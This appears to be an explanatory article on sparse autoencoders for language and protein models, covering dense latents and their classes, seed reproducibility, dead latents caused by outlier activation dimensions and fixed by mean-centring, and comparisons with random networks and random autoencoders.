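$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(\mathbf{w}^{\text{enc}}_i,\mathbf{w}^{\text{enc}}_j\big)\cdot\mathrm{sim}\big(\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i,\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_j\big)$$

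where sim is cosine similarity, **w**ᵉⁿᶜ holds the weights that read a latent from the activations and **w**ᵈᵉᶜ is its direction. If both similarities are −0.95, the score is 0.90. Two near-copies with similarities of +0.95 would score the same, but the researchers checked and found that high scores came only from opposite pairs. Most latents with a density above 30% scored more than 0.9. The pattern also held in GPT-2 and in both TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders.

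If the network stores a continuous quantity along a line, we would expect an opposite pair of latents. Suppose the quantity is Gaussian and each latent activates when the quantity is more than half a standard deviation from the mean on that latent's side. Each latent is then active on 31% of tokens. Raising the threshold to one standard deviation lowers this density to 16%, although the quantity itself is unchanged.

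### What dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents into six classes, mainly using a set of published autoencoders with about 16,000 latents per layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Class | What the latents follow | Criterion | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation above 0.4 in magnitude | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10, text throughout |
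| Context-binding | A topic that differs from text to text | Over 75% of changes under steering go the right way | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token, some of which regulate entropy | Over 0.2 of the encoder weight in ten such directions | 40% of dense latents at layer 25 |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most promoted or most suppressed share it | 20% of dense latents at layer 25 |
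| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) | Early layers |
| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 | One pair in most layers |

The researchers give numerical shares only for the nullspace and alphabet classes, and plot the others by layer. Twenty-one alphabet latents make up 20% of the dense latents at layer 25, so that layer has about 105 in total. The two classes together cover up to 60% of these. Across the whole model, however, the researchers say they have explained less than half of the dense latents.

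Even that figure depends on what counts as an explanation. A position latent with a rank correlation of 0.4 could still mostly follow something else. The principal-component label describes a latent's direction, and the researchers found no clear meaning for most latents with this label. They chose the cut-offs for illustration, and some latents met the criteria for two classes.

The evidence is strongest where an intervention supports the label. When Sun and colleagues removed the variation along one pair of nullspace latents, the entropy of the model's predictions fell, meaning that the model spread probability over fewer tokens. The effect was much weaker when they kept RMSNorm's scale fixed. This suggests that the pair raises entropy by lengthening the whole vector, so that RMSNorm shrinks the parts that determine the next token. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy.

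For the context-binding class, the researchers let the model continue a text while pushing its activations towards one latent of a pair or the other. A second language model judged which latent's earlier passages the continuation resembled. In one text, a pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. For the pairs listed, the judge rated 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when its example passages came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. This supports the idea that the latents stand for different topics in different texts, though the researchers can't rule out a single abstract meaning that is hard to describe.

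### A real subspace without fixed axes

The retraining test can't show that each dense latent has one meaning, because it removes all of them together. Suppose a network stores two unrelated quantities, *a* and *b*, along perpendicular directions. One autoencoder might have latents for *a* and *b*, and another for (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2. Both pairs span the same plane, so removing it would prevent dense latents in either case, even though each latent in the second autoencoder mixes *a* and *b*.

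When concepts are rare, sparsity favours the first of these descriptions, because if only *a* is present, the first autoencoder needs one active latent and the second needs two. If both quantities are present on most tokens, the two descriptions are about equally sparse, so the choice between them may depend on the random starting weights. Sun and colleagues mention this problem, and also suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

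The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that autoencoders trained with different random seeds learn the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. Sparse latents also vary between seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that only 30% of latents were shared across seeds in an autoencoder with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B.

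High frequency alone doesn't make a latent less reproducible. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that latents that recur across seeds are active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for those that don't. But these averages mostly describe latents far below the 10% threshold, so they don't show whether dense latents are equally reproducible.

### Latents that are never active

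Dead latents are the opposite extreme, because no input activates them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reported that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. Better starting weights and an additional loss term reduced this to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million latents. These techniques work much less well for some networks.

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) used the same autoencoder settings on two networks and found almost no dead latents for GPT-2, but 72% for AlphaFold3, a protein structure model. In their lay summary for the ICML conference, they report that 50% to 95% of latents are dead for many networks, especially in biology and vision. They attribute the problem to outlier dimensions with large, nearly constant values, such as dimension 296 in Bird-MAE.

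Before training, the biases are zero and the weights **w**ᵢ of each latent point in a random direction. If **μ** is the average activation vector, the input to the latent's ReLU is

$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}+\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

The first term is the same for every token, and only the second depends on the input. Suppose one dimension always holds 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. A weight of −0.01 on the large dimension contributes −10, which the variation in the other dimensions is too small to offset, so the latent is dead. A weight of +0.01 makes the latent active on every token.

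Simon and colleagues measure the strength of this effect with

$$\gamma=\frac{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\sigma}\rVert}$$

where **σ** holds the standard deviation of each dimension. If the varying term is Gaussian, its largest value over 100,000 tokens is about 4.26 standard deviations above zero. A latent is dead if its constant term is too negative for even that value to make up, which happens with probability

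$$P(\text{dead by ReLU})=\Phi\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. This gives 0.001% for γ = 1, 30% for γ = 8 and 39% for γ = 15, and it can never exceed 50%. By symmetry, the same share of latents is active on every token.

In a TopK autoencoder, a latent must also be among the *k* largest of *n*, so more of them die. For large γ, the probability is about

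$$P(\text{dead by TopK})\approx\Phi\left(t_k-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right),\qquad t_k=\Phi^{-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

With *k* = 64 and *n* = 8,192, the formula gives 97% dead latents for γ = 8 and 98% for γ = 15. AlphaFold3, with a γ of about 15, started with 98%. The protein model ESM3, with a γ of about 8 in the layer tested, started with 83%, below the 97% from the formula. Heavy tails may explain part of this gap, because a rare large value can activate a latent that the Gaussian formula counts as dead.

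Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents at the start was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. Layers of the same model are not independent observations, so 454 overstates the amount of evidence. But the researchers also varied γ directly in artificial data, and dead latents increased with γ every time.

### Subtracting the mean

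The remedy is to subtract the average activation before training, or equivalently to start the autoencoder's bias at that average. This reduced dead latents at the start from 83% to almost none for ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3. It also helped the autoencoder find more of 187 known biological concepts in ESM3:

| Latents | Concepts found without centring | Concepts found with centring |
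|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

An autoencoder can learn the average by itself, but too slowly. In artificial data with γ of 30 or more, its bias had moved only 50% to 70% of the way to the average after 2 million steps. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias, latents that were dead by ReLU never recovered, which is good evidence that the bias is the bottleneck.

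The paper reports that subtracting the average did not eliminate dead latents in the genome model Evo1, although the lay summary claims it did so in every model tested. In Evo1, 73% of latents were still dead at the start of training and about 58% at the end. Four directions hold 99% of the variance in Evo1's activations, so latents that point elsewhere are rarely selected to activate. Rescaling all directions to equal variance solved the problem.

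This work also suggests checking dense latents by centring the activations. If a latent is active on nearly every token only because it points towards the average activation, centring should make it respond to the input. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that dense latents are unusually similar to the autoencoder's bias vector, so some may partly represent a constant. The retraining test can't exclude this, because removing the dense subspace would also remove the constant. However, a constant can't explain the antipodal pairs, because it would keep one latent of each pair always active and the other inactive, whereas each is active on many tokens.

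### Random networks and random autoencoders

Applying a sparse autoencoder to an untrained network can also reveal structure that the autoencoder itself imposes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with the same models at their initial weights and with copies whose weights they had replaced with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance.

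A language model explained 100 latents per autoencoder from example texts, then used each explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a token new random noise as its embedding. A random network still treats the same word the same way each time, so a latent that responds to one word is easy to explain even if the network has learned nothing about that word.

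Trained and random networks did differ in which tokens activated each latent. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while most latents in random networks still responded to only one or a few. The scores also separated trained from random networks better in small models, and Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a clear difference in one-layer transformers.

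Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They fixed the latents' directions at random values, kept them close to random values, or fixed the weights that determine when each latent is active. The best of these versions scored about as well as normal autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 compared with 0.72). A plausible label or a successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a latent matches a direction the network uses. The steering results for context-binding latents would be more convincing if random directions within the dense subspace worked less well.

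They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with frequencies between 0.0003% and 6%. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. Within that frequency range, at least, these autoencoders were more likely to find frequent features than rare ones.

Heap and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include how often latents are active, so it can't show whether random networks produce dense latents. It would be useful to count these in the retraining test. Some principal-component latents might well appear, since even random activations have a direction of greatest variance, but alphabet latents should not, because random output weights contain no information about spelling.
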